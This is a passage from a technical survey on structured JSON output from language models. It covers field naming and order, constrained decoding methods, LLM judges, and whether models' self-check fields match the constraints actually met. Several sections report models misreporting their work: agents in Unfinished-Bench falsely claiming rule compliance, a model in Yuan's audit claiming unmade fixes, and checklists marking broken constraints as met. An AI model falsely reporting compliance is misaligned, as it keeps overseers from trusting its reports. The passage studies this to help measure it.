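A field's name is also part of the model's context when it writes the value. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (Le, 2026) kept a reasoning field and an answer field in the same order and changed only the reasoning field's name, which was either the neutral `steps` or the long "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps".

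The prompt described the schema and the software enforced it, so Le could put the long name in the prompt, the enforced schema, or both. The table gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model | `steps` in both | Long name in enforced schema only | Long name in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 75.1 | 79.4 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.3 | 89.1 | 88.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 63.4 | 69.8 | 76.7 |
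| Qwen2.5 Coder 14B | 87.6 | 89.8 | 91.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4 | 15.4 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.5 | 48.5 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5 | 76.4 | 82.8 |

Le emphasises that a field name can help one model and hurt another, citing the 12-point drop for Llama 3.2 3B. But that drop occurred when the prompt specified `steps` and the software forced a different name, a mismatch most developers would avoid. With the long name in both places, six of the seven models improved. Six also improved on a harder set of problems, though mostly by less than three points. Le tried only one long name on a schema with two fields, so the results support testing a descriptive name rather than adopting this one.

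### Models that reason before writing any JSON

If a reasoning model has already solved the problem in its hidden chain of thought, it can put `answer` first and copy the result. The `reasoning` field then restates that earlier work, so its position should matter much less.

Direct tests of field order on models that reason privately are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from Sin and colleagues, who repeated their experiment with private reasoning turned on. Telling models to justify their answer after giving it still helped open models, but highly capable models gained less or did slightly worse. This fits the idea that private reasoning makes the visible order less important, but they varied an instruction and not the order of fields.

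Private reasoning also helps only if the model does enough of it. At a low effort setting, a model may begin the JSON with little or no reasoning, and an answer-first schema then makes it commit to an answer before working it out. Even when the model reasons enough, the position of a self-check matters, because the model may change its private draft while writing `content`.

### CRANE: switching the mask on and off

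Reasoning can also go outside the JSON. Formatting the answer after the reasoning often recovers lost accuracy, as the previous section showed. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to reason first and format afterwards in a single response, and gives a mathematical argument for why some schemas make reasoning impossible.

A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of computation for each token. It can solve longer problems by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. If the schema allows only `true` or `false`, the model has to reach its answer in a single step. Banerjee and colleagues prove that a model restricted to a finite set of outputs cannot solve some problems that it could solve by writing out intermediate steps, such as determining whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way streets.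 The proof assumes that two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NL, are different, as most theorists believe.

The remedy is to enlarge the grammar:

```
G_a → R G
```

Here *G* is the original grammar for the answer, *R* is any reasoning text, and the new grammar *G*ₐ requires the reasoning to come first. A JSON schema with a free-text `reasoning` field before `answer` already has this form. The proof is therefore an argument against answer-only schemas, such as the forced function call Fan used when GPT-4o-mini scored 10%, but not against JSON in general.

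CRANE itself works as follows:

1. The prompt and its examples teach the model to put formal expressions between two markers, such as `<<` and `>>`.
2. The model starts writing without a mask.
3. When the opening marker appears, the software turns on the mask for the answer's grammar.
4. When the closing marker appears, the software turns the mask off, and the model may go on reasoning or open another expression.

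Banerjee and colleagues tested CRANE on GSM-Symbolic, a version of GSM8K in which the answer is a formula with variables instead of a number. The table gives percentage accuracy for six of the nine models they used.

| Model | Mask throughout, answer only | Free reasoning, no mask | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 22 | 26 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 29 | 29 | 38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26 | 30 | 33 |
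| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 13 | 21 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 14B | 42 | 42 | 45 |
| QwQ 32B | 38 | 43 | 46 |

CRANE did best for every model, but it beat constant masking and free reasoning for different reasons. With the mask on throughout, Qwen2.5 Math 7B wrote about 27 tokens, which left no room to work through the problem. With CRANE it wrote about 159. The advantage over free reasoning may come mostly from fewer syntax errors. For the same model, the share of valid formulas rose 12 points, from 82% to 94%, which could account for the whole nine-point gain in accuracy.

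Five of the six models in the table produced valid formulas less often with CRANE than with the mask on throughout, by one to five percentage points. CRANE enforces the grammar only after the model writes the opening marker, so it can't guarantee valid output if the marker never appears. The method also requires access to the model's token probabilities, which rules out many commercial services. The 600-token limit was short for reasoning models such as QwQ, so these results don't show how CRANE would affect them in normal use.

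### Draft-conditioned constrained decoding

Reddy and colleagues split the work into two calls. In the first, the model writes a draft in free text. In the second, the same model or a smaller one receives the prompt and the draft, and writes the JSON with the mask on from the first token. Unlike CRANE, this method returns only JSON, so a program doesn't have to strip away other text.

The method aims to increase what Reddy and colleagues call the feasible mass, the total probability that the model gives to valid tokens. It is the sum at the bottom of the masking formula given earlier:

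```
feasible mass = Σ_v [ p(v) · valid(v) ]
distortion at one step = log( 1 / feasible mass )
```

As an invented example, suppose a model is about to begin its response with "The answer is" and gives an opening bracket a probability of 1%. Forcing the bracket causes a distortion of log(1 / 0.01) ≈ 4.6. If the model has already written its response in a draft, the bracket may have a probability of 90%, and the distortion falls to about 0.1. The total distortion is the sum over all steps, averaged over the outputs the software might produce.

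The table shows the percentage accuracy of JSON written directly and JSON written after a free-text draft. In both cases, the schema has a list of `steps` before `answer`. The draft column shows how often the draft had the right answer.

| Model | GSM8K: direct | GSM8K: after draft | MATH-500: draft alone | MATH-500: direct | MATH-500: after draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.2 | 39.0 | 24.6 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
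| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 49.4 | 73.9 | 45.6 | 15.0 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 73.2 | 84.5 | 54.2 | 33.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.6 | 91.3 | 71.4 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.9 | 83.0 | 39.2 | 28.6 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86.4 | 95.2 | 76.0 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

All six models did better when the reasoning was outside the JSON, so putting a reasoning field first was not enough. Nearly all of the loss on MATH-500 appeared when the mask was on, whereas Lee and colleagues attributed a larger share to the request for JSON itself.

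Part of the gain comes from extra tokens. When Reddy and colleagues gave both methods the same total of 600 tokens, the advantage for Qwen2.5 1.5B on MATH-500 fell from 23 points to 3.4. With 900 tokens, the advantage for the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 6.4 points to 3.6.

Converting a draft in a second call can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one, and it almost never corrects a wrong one. In the four models Reddy and colleagues examined, 73% to 84% of correct drafts led to a correct final answer, while at most 3.3% of wrong drafts did. A developer who keeps the drafts can compare each draft's answer with the final one and flag any that differ.

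Feasible mass is a rough guide to accuracy. Across sampled drafts, it had a 0.71 correlation with a correct final answer. But when Reddy and colleagues sampled five drafts per problem, choosing by majority vote scored higher than choosing by feasible mass (50.0% against 47.0% for one model and 39.4% against 35.2% for another).

They also tested a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. It scored 63.2% on MATH-500 in free text, 51.2% when the mask applied only to the answer after its thinking, and 62.6% when a second model wrote the JSON from the first model's draft. So the mask lowered this model's score even though it did not apply to the thinking. However, the second model may have been better at writing JSON, and larger reasoning models lost far less accuracy in the experiments described earlier.

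The test most relevant to the kettle shop used prose. A judge model compared summaries of up to 256 tokens and chose those written from a draft about 80% of the time. The judge was from the Qwen family, and drafting a text and then condensing it may improve it with or without a mask.

### Attentive reasoning queries

CRANE and drafting leave the model free to reason as it likes. Karov and colleagues do the opposite with attentive reasoning queries, in which the names of the JSON fields are questions that the developer has chosen. The model first answers leading questions, which make it restate the relevant instructions and work through the task. It then writes the response and, optionally, answers further questions that check it. For the kettle, a short version might look like this:

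```json
{
  "what_length_must_the_description_have": "40 to 60 words",
  "which_word_must_it_avoid": "best",
  "content": "...",
  "followed_all_instructions": true
}
```

Karov and colleagues built their templates for Parlant, a framework for customer-service agents that follow rules such as "when a client asks for a drink, check if it is in stock". For each rule, the template repeats the condition, followed by a field for a rationale and then one for whether the condition applies. It also repeats the action, followed by a field for whether the agent has already taken it. The last field is a score from 1 to 10, and Parlant normally applies the rule if the score is 6 or more.

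This design relies on recent text strongly influencing what the model writes next. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) offers some support. Qwen2.5-7B solved 41% of 100 GSM8K problems when the reasoning in the prompt ended with a wrong answer, compared with 94% when the same kind of wrong answer appeared in a header before the question. The researchers supplied the reasoning, and a model may treat its own text differently. But the result suggests that restating a rule wrongly just before `content` could do more harm than not restating it.

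The experiment ran GPT-4o five times on each of 87 scenarios. In 22 scenarios the model only had to choose the rules that applied, and in the other 65 it also had to call tools and reply to the customer.

| Method | Choosing rules (%) | Full task (%) | All scenarios (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 70.4 | 85.3 | 81.5 |
| Free reasoning | 80.9 | 87.8 | 86.1 |
| Attentive reasoning queries | 84.2 | 92.2 | 90.2 |

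In scenarios, the differences are:

```
queries against free reasoning:  87 · (0.9017 − 0.8605) ≈ 3.6
queries against no reasoning:    87 · (0.9017 − 0.8154) ≈ 7.5
```

The queries' lead over free reasoning is small. As a rough guide, suppose the two methods differed on only four scenarios and the queries won all four. If each scenario were a coin toss, a split that uneven would still occur 12.5% of the time. The lead over no reasoning is more convincing, since a split of eight to none would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

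The comparison with free reasoning also gave the queries an advantage, because their prompts included worked examples with every question answered, while the free-reasoning prompts showed only the final response. The queries used more tokens in two of Parlant's three modules, 596 against 330 for writing messages and 550 against 180 for calling tools. In the module that chooses rules, they did better with fewer tokens, 289 against 405, which is the best evidence that the questions themselves help. Karov and colleagues work for Emcie, the company that makes Parlant, and they acknowledge that the method still needs testing on scenarios not used to develop it.

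None of these figures measures whether the recorded checks are true. If the model had written `"followed_all_instructions": true` in every run, about 90% of those values would be correct, because about 90% of the runs succeeded. But the failed runs would also be marked `true`, so a program filtering on that field would catch none of the failures. To measure the check's value, a researcher would have to compare it with an independent score for each run, especially the failed ones.

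One field in Parlant's template is purely an instruction written as a check. Its name is an instruction to capitalise words from the rule in the model's explanations, and the template already sets its value to `true`. The field may well improve the explanations, but it would contain `true` even if the model capitalised nothing.

### Judges that solve the task first

Reasoning before a verdict does little good if the work under review has already misled the judge. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, examines a defence against this. The judge solves the task and commits to its own answer before it sees the candidate's solution, then accepts the candidate only if the two match. Gozel cites Zhou's earlier measurements, in which judges accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when they reasoned step by step with the candidate in view, but only 1.2% when they committed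 to their own answer first.

Gozel had Claude Sonnet 5 write solutions to four small programming tasks, in twelve rounds of eight. The two highest-scoring solutions from each round became the starting point for the next. Half of the score came from tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden tests, which did not affect selection, checked whether the code was correct. The table shows how many of the 96 solutions in each of two runs scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests.

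| Task | Ordinary judge | Commit-first judge |
|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

The other two tasks were so easy that Sonnet solved them from the first round. On the duration task, the judge's solution was wrong because it accepted malformed input. In one run, the candidates ended up passing 66.7% of the hidden tests, the same share as the judge's solution.

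The success on the interval task may be partly luck. In a separate test, Opus solved that task in only one of three attempts. At that rate, it would solve the task in both runs one time in nine, though three attempts are too few for a reliable estimate. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it in all three attempts. When Haiku served as the ordinary judge, only 4 of the 96 solutions scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. Gozel sensibly recommends having a judge attempt the task before trusting it with either method. The experiment is small, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated judges.

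In the interval task, the faulty code merged the intervals (1, 2) and (3, 4), which do not touch. Opus, as the ordinary judge, found the responsible line and described accurately what it did, but gave it as a reason for a perfect score. The explanation in a reasoning field can therefore be specific and accurate about the code while supporting the wrong verdict.

Gozel did not vary whether the explanation came before or after the score, so the experiment can't show that Opus made up its reasons afterwards. Other work shows that a later explanation can contradict the decision. Villuri and colleagues found that, on up to 5.5% of pairs, judges gave one verdict first and then reached the other in their reasoning. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026), a fine-tuned model correctly answered a question about an image, but its rationale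 was partly inconsistent with that answer.

In such cases, a JSON object that puts the verdict first would store the abandoned verdict, and a program that reads only that field would use it. The same applies to self-checks. If the shop wants the model to explain `length_40_to_60`, the explanation should come after `content` but before the `true` or `false`, so that the model can at least try to count the words before it gives a value.

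## Whether reported checks match the constraints actually met

A model may miscount the words in a description even if it counts them before filling in `length_40_to_60`. To find out how often its checks are right, a researcher has to compare them with tests that don't rely on the model.

### Scoring a check

The researcher collects a large set of unfiltered outputs and runs code to test whether the content of each one meets the constraint. The researcher then sorts the outputs into a two-by-two table by the test result and the value of the model's self-check field.

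Suppose the shop does this for 1,000 kettle descriptions, 800 of which have the right length. The model marks 98% of those as `true`, but it also marks 90% of the other 200 as `true`. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Right length | Wrong length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked `true` | 784 | 180 | 964 |
| Marked `false` | 16 | 20 | 36 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

If the shop publishes only the descriptions marked `true`, 784 of the 964, or 81%, will have the right length, compared with 80% if it publishes everything. The false-pass rate, the share of failures that the model marks as passes, is 180 / 200 = 90%. The filter stops the other 20 bad descriptions, along with 16 good ones.

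This problem is hard to see from overall agreement. The field is right for 784 + 20 = 804 descriptions (80.4%), only four more than the 800 that a program would get right by always writing `true`.

Agreement also depends on how often the content complies. If only 200 of the 1,000 descriptions had the right length and the model marked them in the same way, agreement would fall to 27.6%, although the model would be no worse at checking. The share of passes that are right changes for the same reason:

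```
share of passes that are right = b·t / [ b·t + (1 − b)·f ]
                               = 0.8·0.98 / (0.8·0.98 + 0.2·0.90) ≈ 0.81
```

Here *b* is the base rate, the share of outputs that comply; *t* is the share of compliant outputs marked `true`; and *f* is the false-pass rate. When *f* equals *t*, the result is *b*, so the check adds no information. If *f* fell to 10%, about 98% of the outputs marked `true` would comply.

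Researchers often correct agreement for chance with Cohen's kappa. This compares the observed agreement with what would result if the same numbers of `true` and `false` fell on the outputs at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. In the kettle example:

```
expected = 0.964·0.8 + 0.036·0.2 ≈ 0.778
kappa    = (0.804 − 0.778) / (1 − 0.778) ≈ 0.12
```

*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) compared two outside checks of the same constraints, one by code and one by a judge model. They agreed in 96.3% of 2,981 cases, mostly because both found few failures. But kappa was only 0.16, because the judge reported a failure in 3.9% of cases and the code in only 0.5%.

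The precision of a false-pass rate depends on the number of failures, not on the number of outputs. If 1,000 descriptions contain only ten failures and the model catches all ten, its actual false-pass rate could still be as high as 26%, because at that rate it would catch all ten about 5% of the time.

The code used to verify self-checks must also be correct. Yuan had AI auditors review a program that tested whether answers met explicit requests. The review included 94 cases in which the program had reported a violation of a request about structure, such as the number of items. The first auditor judged only 30 of these reports correct. It found that the program had measured wrongly in 49 cases, for instance by not counting the elements of a JSON array as items, and had misread the request in the other 15. If a checker like this were used to verify a model's self-checks, many correct ones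 would look like false passes.

### Base rates by type of constraint

Models meet some kinds of constraint far more often than others, so a model that simply guesses `true` in a self-check field will be right more often for some constraints than for others. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 36 kinds of constraint. Each prompt contained one to twelve constraints, and code scored every answer.

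The two middle columns below show some of Vasileva's results. The last column is calculated from the rates for prompts with 1 to 12 constraints, using the invented check from the kettle example, which marks 98% of successes and 90% of failures as `true`.

| Constraint | Met when asked alone (%) | Met in prompts with 1 to 12 constraints (%) | `true` values that would be right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
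| Avoid a forbidden word | 98 | 90 | 91 |
| Include required words | 98 | 80 | 81 |
| Write a set number of sentences | 100 | 54 | 56 |
| Write a set number of paragraphs | 100 | 40 | 42 |
| Use numbers that add up to a set total | 49 | 34 | 36 |
| Write a sentence that gives its own word count | 22 | 13 | 14 |

The same nearly worthless check would appear accurate for forbidden words and very inaccurate for counting. If a shop finds that `avoids_best` is right 98% of the time, this probably shows only that the model rarely writes "best". To find out whether the model can tell when it has used the word, the shop would need a fair number of descriptions that contain it, and these are rare.

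The kettle prompt has three constraints, so its rates would probably fall between the two middle columns. Vasileva's figures also count refusals as failures. Refusals made up about half of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4's failures on prompts that could be satisfied, and a refusal leaves no content to mark. The answers these models did write therefore complied at a higher rate than the figures show.

A single field covering all constraints should be `true` much less often than a field covering one. In prompts with eight constraints, the models met any given constraint about 41% of the time, but met all eight in only 5.7% of prompts. Even GPT-5.5, which did best, met every constraint in less than half of the prompts once there were seven. If a model fills in `true` by default, a field like `followed_all_instructions` from Karov and colleagues' templates will be wrong far more often than a field like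 `avoids_best`. A program can also use separate fields to decide which constraint to test first.

### Counting

The last row of the table is close to a self-check, because the model has to make a true statement about its own text. For example, "This sentence has five words" would pass. On average, the 15 models succeeded on 22% of prompts that asked for nothing else. Some of them are older models, such as Llama 3.1, so the best models may do considerably better.

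Yuan used a program to search 233 Chinese answers from Qwen models with 3 and 14 billion parameters for unrequested claims about length. It found 29 answers containing either a count or a claim that the text met the length requirement. Twelve of the claims were true, 16 were false, and Yuan could not check the other. One answer included a claim that the text had more than the required 501 characters, but it had 438. None of the 233 answers contained an outright admission that the text was too short.

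The scoring was fairly generous, since a stated count could be off by 10% and still pass. But the sample makes the models look worse than they would in ordinary use, because all of the answers came from prompts on which the model's first attempt had broken a request. The 16 false claims also don't give a false-pass rate, because the model made no claim about length in most of the answers. A required self-check field would have forced it to make one every time.

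In a second audit, Yuan told a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model which requests its answers had not met and what the targets were, then asked it to fix only those problems and report on each. The model reported 25 items as fixed, but 18 of them were not. In 13 of the 27 answers, it returned only the report, without the repaired text, so some of the false reports may concern changes it never wrote down.

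Eighteen out of 25 is 72%. If the items are treated as independent, the true share could plausibly lie between 52% and 86%, but the real uncertainty is larger because several items came from the same answer. All the models in both audits were from one family and ran in a compressed form that can lower quality. The audits are good evidence that such false reports happen, but not of how often a leading model makes them.

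Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-Verify-Refine*, tested checking more directly by asking three models whether a response met a given constraint. Mistral 7B was right 53.1% of the time, Llama 3.1 8B 55.7% and Llama 3 8B 56.8%. Zhang and colleagues compare this to random guessing, a fair comparison if about half of the responses failed. If most of them complied, the models would have done better by always answering "yes".

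These three models are small and date from 2024, so the result is mostly of historical interest. But the models already had the finished text, so they can't have failed because they were filling in the check before the content existed.

Newer models have improved, but checking their own answers still helps some of them very little. Vasileva asked three models to check and revise their own answers. The share of prompts with every constraint met rose by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but didn't change for Claude Opus 4.7, even though Opus had first met every constraint in only about half of the prompts. Opus may have missed its errors, failed to repair them, or repaired some while introducing others. A two-by-two table comparing its verdicts with whether the constraints were actually met would distinguish missed errors from the two repair problems.

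### Arithmetic

The best evidence on larger models with JSON output concerns the totals they report. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 200 planning problems, such as deciding which warehouses to open or which employees should work which shifts. The models had to return a solution in JSON that fitted a schema, with the providers' structured output features turned on. The models also reported the objective value, the total cost, profit or other quantity that the solution should minimise or maximise.

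A program then recomputed this total from the plan the model returned. A mismatch therefore means that the model reported the wrong total, not that its plan was bad.

| Model | Wrong values out of 200 | Largest error (%) | Median error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 104.5 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 22 | 128.9 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24 | 125.9 | 10.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 | 107.0 | 9.4 |
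| o4-mini | 26 | 129.3 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 34 | 9,999,900 | 20.9 |

The models got 10% to 17% of the totals wrong, usually by more than a rounding error. This happened even though the OpenAI and Anthropic models could reason at length before answering. Opus 4.6 may look slightly better than it was, because it produced no usable solution on 13 tasks, mostly after running out of tokens.

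Gemini's largest error was a value 100,000 times too high, from a group of portfolio problems in which the model confused units, for example by reporting a return of 105.7 instead of 0.1057. A schema with a sensible maximum for that field could have caught this. On one task, GPT-5.2-pro returned a correct assignment but reported 2.3 times its true value, an error that such a limit could not have caught. A program that chose between solutions by their reported values could reject a good one because of such an error.

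A reported total doesn't show whether a plan meets its constraints. The reported cost can be correct even if the plan sends a driver to a customer at the wrong time. The six models broke at least one constraint, or returned nothing usable, in 35% to 55.5% of tasks. The mismatches show that strong models can misreport a value that a program can compute exactly from their JSON, but they don't show how often models report that a constraint is met when it isn't.

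### Constraints on meaning

Kruthof's study covers constraints that often take judgement to assess. Each of its 38 research briefs sets five to eight hard constraints, such as a budget limit or a required method, and lists forbidden moves. Seven models each wrote a proposal and revised it over six turns. In the main condition, the user kept asking for more, with requests such as "Make it more novel".

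After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model in a separate call to restate the original constraints. A judge model scored the final proposal's adherence from 0 to 4, where 4 meant it fully respected every hard constraint. The "knows-but-violates" rate is the share of these runs in which the last restatement was at least 80% accurate but the proposal scored below 4.

| Model | Rate with Claude Opus 4.6 as judge (%) | Rate with GPT-5.4 as judge (%) |
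|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9 | 42.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8 | 68.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 55.4 | 95.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0 | 98.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3 | 96.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4 | 96.1 |

The restatements were nearly perfect, so forgetting can't explain these results. But the measure's name is too strong. With Opus as the judge, 91% of the runs counted as violations scored 3, meaning the proposal stretched a constraint or handled it ambiguously without clearly breaking it. Most scores were 3 or 4, next to the cutoff, so GPT-5.4's slightly stricter judging multiplied some of the rates.

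The drop in adherence under pressure is more reliable than the rates themselves, because both judges found about the same drop. Human raters also found a drop, with at least one clear violation in 15 of the 41 pressured proposals they read, compared with 2 of 26 proposals written in a single turn.

Restating a constraint is not the same as claiming to have met it. For self-check fields, a smaller part of the study is more useful. The prompts asked for a checklist of the constraints, which the models placed at the end of the final proposal, so these checks came after the content. Kruthof compared the checklists of five commercial models with a judge's verdict on each constraint:

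| | Judge: met | Judge: stretched or broken |
|---|---|---|
| In the checklist, not flagged as unmet | 4,052 | 229 |
| In the checklist, flagged as unmet | 0 | 0 |

The five models marked 223 of the 229 stretched or broken constraints as met, 27 of them with some hedging, and gave no clear verdict on the other six. If "not flagged" counts as a pass, the checklists match the judge's verdicts in 4,052 of 4,281 cases (95%) but catch none of the failures. The program in the kettle example, which always reports `true`, would get the same result.

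The judge's labels are unreliable, which affects the right-hand column. Claude Opus 4.6 reread 50 of the cases marked as stretched or broken, without seeing the earlier verdicts. It had originally judged 27 of them, and GPT-5.4 had judged the rest. On rereading, it found that the proposal departed from the constraint in only 6 cases and didn't in 19. It called the other 25 unclear, often because the proposal gave no breakdown to support its claim of meeting a budget. Some of the 229 were therefore probably acceptable, so it would be wrong to call 223 / 229 a false-pass rate of 97%.

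But relabelling can't change the zeros in the bottom row. The checklists could be right only if none of the 4,281 entries concerned a real failure, which the human ratings make very unlikely. Humans and the judge both labelled 486 constraints. The humans found 27 clear violations, 21 of which the judge had marked as met.

The checklists may partly explain this gap. Kruthof removed them before showing the proposals to the human raters, but the judge's input included them, and it may have treated some of the models' claims as true. Anyone who uses a second model to score self-checks can avoid this by first removing the self-check fields from its input.

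Kruthof also reminded the models of the brief after the second and fourth turns. These reminders resemble the repeated instructions in Karov and colleagues' templates. The knows-but-violates rate fell from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3 but barely changed for Llama. A field that restates a constraint may help some models meet it, but the restatement is not evidence that they met it.

### Rules about what an agent may do

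Some constraints limit a model's actions instead of its text. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examines AI agents that break rules while working on a task, and sorts the final report after each judged violation into one of five types. Its sample has 177 such reports from 11 models:

| Final report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely reports compliance | 60 | 34% |
| Describes the action without calling it a violation | 49 | 28% |
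| Discloses the violation with a justification | 42 | 24% |
| Discloses the violation | 24 | 14% |
| Leaves it out | 2 | 1% |

Every run in the sample contained a violation, so 34% is a direct estimate of the false-pass rate for reports in free text. The rate varies widely between models. Muse Glimmer 30B falsely reported compliance in 12 of 19 cases, Gemma 4 26B in 12 of 20, and Qwen 3.8 27B in none of 10. Although Qwen had only 10 cases, a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

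A true/false field would change these numbers because it would remove the second option in the table. In 49 reports, the reader could learn what the agent had done and decide whether it broke a rule. With only a `followed_rules` field, the model would have had to choose a value, and these results don't show which one it would have chosen. If it had chosen `true` in all 49, the false-pass rate would have been 62%. A developer who wants such a field should therefore also ask for a plain description of the actions.

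### Confidence fields

Some schemas require a number instead of `true` or `false`. Verma's pipeline, for example, ended with an answer and a confidence score. Such a score can indicate doubt, but the developer still needs to know what a value of 0.8 means.

Researchers usually test calibration by grouping outputs by their reported confidence and measuring the share of each group that meets the constraint. If about 80% of the outputs marked 0.8 comply, and the same holds for the other values, the confidence field is well calibrated.

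Calibration alone doesn't make a confidence field useful. If the model wrote 0.8 for all 1,000 kettle descriptions, the field would be perfectly calibrated, because 800 of them have the right length. But the shop could not use it to choose which ones to publish. Compare that with a second invented model, which writes two different values:

| Model | Reported confidence | Descriptions | Right length |
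|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Second | 0.95 | 800 | 760 |
| Second | 0.20 | 200 | 40 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated, but with the second, the shop could publish only the descriptions marked 0.95. That would block 160 of the 200 failures, along with 40 good descriptions.

The Brier score captures this difference. It is the average squared gap between the reported confidence and the result, which is 1 if the content complies and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better:

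```
first model:   0.8·(1 − 0.8)² + 0.2·(0 − 0.8)² = 0.16
second model:  [ 760·0.05² + 40·0.95² + 40·0.8² + 160·0.2² ] / 1000 = 0.07
```

A program that acts on a confidence field needs a threshold, which turns the field back into a pass or a fail. The shop can fill in the same two-by-two table for several thresholds and choose one.

The studies above measure verdicts, counts and totals, so they don't show how well a confidence field would work. Kruthof's checklists are a reason for caution, because a model that never flags a constraint may also write a high number every time. A field that is always 0.95 has the same weakness as one that is always `true`.

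### How close the evidence comes to the kettle object

None of these studies tests a JSON object with an identifier, several true/false checks and a piece of text. Yuan and *Unfinished-Bench* examine claims in free text, and Kruthof's checklists are part of a longer proposal. In Vasileva's self-counting sentences, the claim is part of the text it describes.

*ConstraintBench* is closest in form, because its JSON contains identifiers, a solution and a reported value that a program can recompute. It also found invented identifiers, and most of the 691 violations in its bin-packing problems were references to bins that didn't exist. But its reported value is a number, and its solutions are plans rather than prose.

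These differences could make the reported checks more or less accurate. A required field makes the model address each constraint by name, which might lead it to report a failure that it would have left out of prose. But the field also forces a verdict where the model would otherwise have given none, and a mask may remove the answer "not sure". The studies also don't compare checks placed before the content with checks placed after it.

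The shop can easily measure this itself, at least for constraints that code can test. It needs to run the same prompts with the checks above `content` and again with them below, keep every output, and fill in a separate table for each check and each order. If a table has 200 failures, as in the kettle example, a measured false-pass rate of 90% would be accurate to within about four percentage points.

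## Why models misjudge their own output, and whether the stated check was used

A false-pass rate shows the shop how often a check is wrong, but not how to improve it. Asking the model to look again will achieve little if it can't recognise the error, but asking the same question in a fresh call might work better if the model judges its own text too kindly. There is evidence for both causes and for three others, though some of it is weak.

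### Making the same mistake twice

A model that mistakes 33 words for about 50 while writing is likely to misjudge the length again when it fills in `length_40_to_60`. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could fix their own errors without outside help. The models answered a question, reviewed their answer and then answered again, with a separate prompt for each step. The table shows percentage accuracy on GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

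| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

Earlier papers had reported large gains from reviews like these. Huang and colleagues found that some of those experiments used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model could not change a correct answer to a wrong one. Another reported gain came from a weak first prompt. On a task of writing text that had to include a given list of concepts, a clearer first prompt scored 81.8% without any review, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%. A shop should therefore state its word limit clearly in the first prompt before it pays for a second pass.

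Those models are now three years old, and the picture has become more varied. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 open models revise their answers (this is not the Zhang of *Divide-Verify-Refine*). Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes/no questions about a passage, but for only 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. The change in accuracy depends on three numbers:

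```
change = (1 − a)·r − a·h

Llama 3.1 8B,  GSM8K:            0.826·0.350 − 0.174·0.191 ≈ +0.26
Llama 3.1 70B, yes/no questions: 0.107·0.350 − 0.893·0.054 ≈ −0.01
```

*a* is the share of first answers that are right, *r* is the share of wrong answers that the model repairs, and *h* is the share of right answers that it breaks. Both models repaired 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller model broke a much larger share of its right answers, but still gained 25.5 points because it had few right answers to lose. A shop whose descriptions mostly comply is closer to the larger model's case, where breaking a small share of the right answers can outweigh repairing a fair share of the wrong ones.

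The 25.5-point gain probably has little to do with spotting errors. Llama 3.1 8B started at 17.4%, but it scored above 80% on GSM8K in experiments described earlier that let it write out its working. The second pass may simply have given it more room to solve the problem.

Some reasoning models spoil fewer of their right answers when they revise. On GSM8K, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in Zhang's study gained 6.5 points and spoiled only 4.2% of its right answers. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, also a reasoning model, corrected 27 wrong answers and spoiled 31 right ones, although about half of its first attempts hit the reasoning-token limit.

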